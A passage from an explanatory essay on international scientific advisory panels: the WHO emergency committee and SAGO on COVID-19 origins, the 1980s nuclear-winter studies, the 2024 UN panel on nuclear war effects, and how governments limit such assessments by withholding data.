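The first figures understated how far the virus had spread. SAGO later explained that China's original definition of a suspected case required pneumonia with fever, abnormal lung images and an abnormal white cell count. It also required either no improvement on antibiotics or a link to the Huanan market or to someone with similar symptoms, so people with mild illness were not counted. China published the first full genome of the virus on 11 January, but SAGO thought that partial and perhaps full sequences might have existed in December. The committee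 could word its advice as it liked, but the data it used depended on another body's definitions and timing.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO set up at its members' request, reviewed these events in 2021. Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, co-chaired it. The panel concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by the committee's first meeting, so the committee lost about a week. It also called February 2020 a lost month, because many governments did little even after the declaration. An earlier declaration might therefore have made less difference than the committee's critics imply.

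There is some evidence of political pressure. The *New York Times* reported in November 2020 that China had made clear it would regard an emergency declaration as a vote of no confidence. The Associated Press obtained recordings from January 2020 in which WHO officials complained privately that China was sharing too little, while WHO was publicly praising China's openness. One official said that China was giving them information 15 minutes before it appeared on state television. WHO had a reason to be polite, since China could have stopped cooperating altogether.

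The committee's members had scientific grounds for disagreement and their discussions were confidential, so none of this proves that pressure changed their advice. A separate review of the International Health Regulations in 2021 proposed that WHO publish more of the information put before these committees and record divided views. It also supported a lower level of alert for outbreaks that fall short of an emergency. Governments instead added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", which took effect in September 2025 but would not have helped a committee that was unsure about the existing level.

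### What scientists learned about nuclear war in the 1980s

Nobody has records of a large nuclear war, so advisers have to predict its effects. In the early 1980s researchers realised that smoke from burning cities could cool the planet, an effect now known as nuclear winter. The International Council of Scientific Unions, a federation of scientific bodies, organised a study through its environmental committee, SCOPE. About 300 scientists from more than 30 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, took part.

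The SCOPE study, published from 1985, concluded that a large war could kill more people through famine than through the explosions. Crops would fail in countries that no weapon had hit, and trade in food and fertiliser would collapse. The study assumed a range of attacks and examined what each would do to the atmosphere and harvests, so it did not require secret war plans.

The UN General Assembly then asked for its own study. The Secretary-General appointed a small group of experts, who reviewed the research and reported in 1988 that a major nuclear war would "entail the high risk of a global environmental disruption". They thought the danger would be greatest if the war took place in the northern summer and struck cities and industrial centres. A more general UN study of nuclear weapons followed in 1991. Global Issues' *A High-Level Panel of Scientists to Review Deadly Threats from Nuclear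 Weapons* (2025) quotes the 1991 study's comparison of one large weapon with all the conventional explosives used in past wars.

Governments did not vote on the wording of the SCOPE or 1988 reports. It is hard to say how much either report influenced them. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaty to eliminate a whole class of nuclear missiles, but they had many other reasons to do so. After the Cold War, interest in the subject faded, and no permanent body kept the findings up to date.

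### The new UN panel on nuclear war

In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/238, led by Ireland and New Zealand, to create the Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War. In committee the month before, 144 states, including China, voted for the draft; 30, including the United States, abstained; and France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against.

The destruction that nuclear explosions cause is well known, but scientists disagree about how a nuclear war would affect the rest of the world. Britain and France argued that a panel would add little because everyone already knew such a war would be devastating. A 2022 study in *Nature Food* estimated that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion people, mostly through famine, and that one between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion. Researchers at Los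 Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had earlier modelled a regional war and found that far less smoke would reach the upper atmosphere. Critics replied that the researchers had modelled a place with too little to burn. Countries without nuclear weapons have an interest in knowing who is right.

The disagreement is easier to understand with an invented calculation. The soot that reaches the upper atmosphere is roughly:

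soot = weapons × area burned by each × fuel per unit of area × share of fuel that becomes soot × share of soot that rises high enough

Suppose 100 weapons each burn 10 square kilometres, with 200,000 tonnes of fuel in each square kilometre. If 2 per cent of the fuel becomes soot and half of the soot rises high enough, the total is 2 million tonnes. If the fuel per square kilometre, the percentage that becomes soot and the share that rises could each be half or double these values, the total could be anywhere from 250,000 to 16 million tonnes, a 64-fold range.

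Governments keep the number of weapons and their targets secret, but the panel can assume several values for these and publish the result for each. Scientists can study the other figures by examining large wildfires, surveying what cities contain and comparing climate models. Military laboratories may have better data on how cities burn, which would help, but the panel can do useful work without it.

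The Secretary-General appointed a panel of 21 experts in fields that include nuclear science, medicine and agriculture. Its remit covers the effects of nuclear war on climate, health, farming, ecosystems and the world economy, from the first days to decades afterwards. Onmanorama (2025), an Indian news site, reports that the panel planned to consult international organisations, the Red Cross, civil society and affected communities, and would send its final report to the General Assembly in 2027.

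The panel first met in September 2025. It chose Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the atomic bombing of Nagasaki, as a deputy chair. According to The Japan Times, he told reporters that the panel hoped to influence nuclear states by showing that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race". His experience is relevant and his motive is easy to understand, but he was announcing a conclusion before the work had begun, and a stronger one than the 1988 experts reached. The nuclear powers could use such remarks to dismiss the report as campaigning, so the panel would be wise to include members who doubt the worst estimates and to send its drafts to outside reviewers.

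By late 2026 the panel was still gathering evidence and had published no findings. Its chair, the Mexican physicist Ana María Cetto Kramis, described its task at an event in April, according to *NPT side event "Effects of a Nuclear War"* (2026) by Pugwash, a scientists' organisation that works on disarmament. Two days later the panel consulted governments, scientists and campaigners in New York, according to Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026). A UN calendar, UNODA's *Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* (2026), lists a week of sessions in Geneva in September. In November, Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) referred to the panel's work as still under way.

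### Control over the text and control over the data

Governments can weaken an assessment without changing its text. No government could delete a sentence from SAGO's report, but China could limit what its members were able to conclude by withholding laboratory records. This form of control is harder to trace than line-by-line approval. When governments cut a graph from an IPCC summary, researchers can compare the drafts, but nobody outside China can tell how the missing records would have changed SAGO's report.

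How much this matters depends on the question. SAGO was asked what happened in one city in late 2019, and no assumption can replace a missing record of it. The nuclear-war panel has to say what would happen if certain weapons hit certain targets, so it can assume the facts that governments hide. Questions about the present are also hard to answer without access, as the emergency committee found. (Companies put the UN's AI panel in a similar position when they withhold test results.)

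Advisers have three main ways to respond. They can use open-source evidence, report refusals, or seek powers of access.

Open-source evidence has already helped advisers study COVID-19. Chinese researchers collected genetic data from the Huanan market in January 2020 but did not release them until 2023. Scientists abroad then found raccoon dog DNA in the data, and SAGO learned of the data only through these scientists. On nuclear war, independent researchers publish estimates of each country's arsenal and of a war's wider effects. *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, from the American non-profit NTI, considers how even a limited exchange could disrupt food, water and finance far from the explosions. In 2025 the US National Academies published their first comprehensive study of nuclear war's environmental effects since 1985, according to *Discussion of the Effects of Nuclear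 War* (2026), a post by the British disarmament group Salisbury CND.

Outsiders see only the evidence that has been released, and a government can release only what suits it. This does more harm to research on a single outbreak than to research on how smoke from a nuclear war would affect crops, which scientists in many countries can repeat.

Advisers lose almost nothing by reporting that a state has refused to share records, and doing so protects their credibility because readers can see which conclusions rest on incomplete evidence. SAGO reported such refusals clearly, but it has not obtained the records. It recommended examining the Wuhan laboratories in its first report, in 2022, and was still asking for the relevant files three years later.

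When a government is usually secretive, its refusal to grant access is weak evidence of guilt. In an invented example, someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a laboratory accident started an outbreak. They expect the government to refuse access 95 per cent of the time if there was an accident, and 80 per cent of the time if there was not, because it dislikes foreign inspectors in any case. After a refusal, their estimate of the chance of an accident should rise only to about 34 per cent (0.285 ÷ 0.845).

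Powers of access would do the most to get this evidence to advisers. The Independent Panel recommended in 2021 that WHO be able to send experts to the site of an outbreak at short notice, but governments have not agreed to this. They adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but postponed its rules for sharing dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences. WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026) shows that they were still negotiating these rules in September 2026, and WHO's *Ninth meeting of the Intergovernmental Working Group (IGWG)* (2026) lists a further round for November. The talks are slow partly because countries that provide samples want a fair share of the resulting vaccines and medicines.

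Such rules could get early sequences to scientists faster in the next pandemic, but they would not give them access to a laboratory's staff health records. That would require states to accept inspections before any of them knew whose laboratory would come under suspicion. States have done this for chemical weapons under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has its own inspectors and a scientific advisory board. The head of the convention's secretariat appoints the board's members.

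The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, began without a scientific advisory body or a system of inspections. National delegations present their own views on new science at its meetings. In 2022, members gave a working group until the end of 2025 to propose ways to strengthen the treaty, including a standing system for scientific advice. Many members favoured combining a forum open to every member state with a smaller group of experts, but the working group failed to reach consensus on a package of measures in December 2024. Experts in such a system could explain what synthetic biology makes possible, but they could not check what a particular laboratory is doing unless governments also agreed to inspections.
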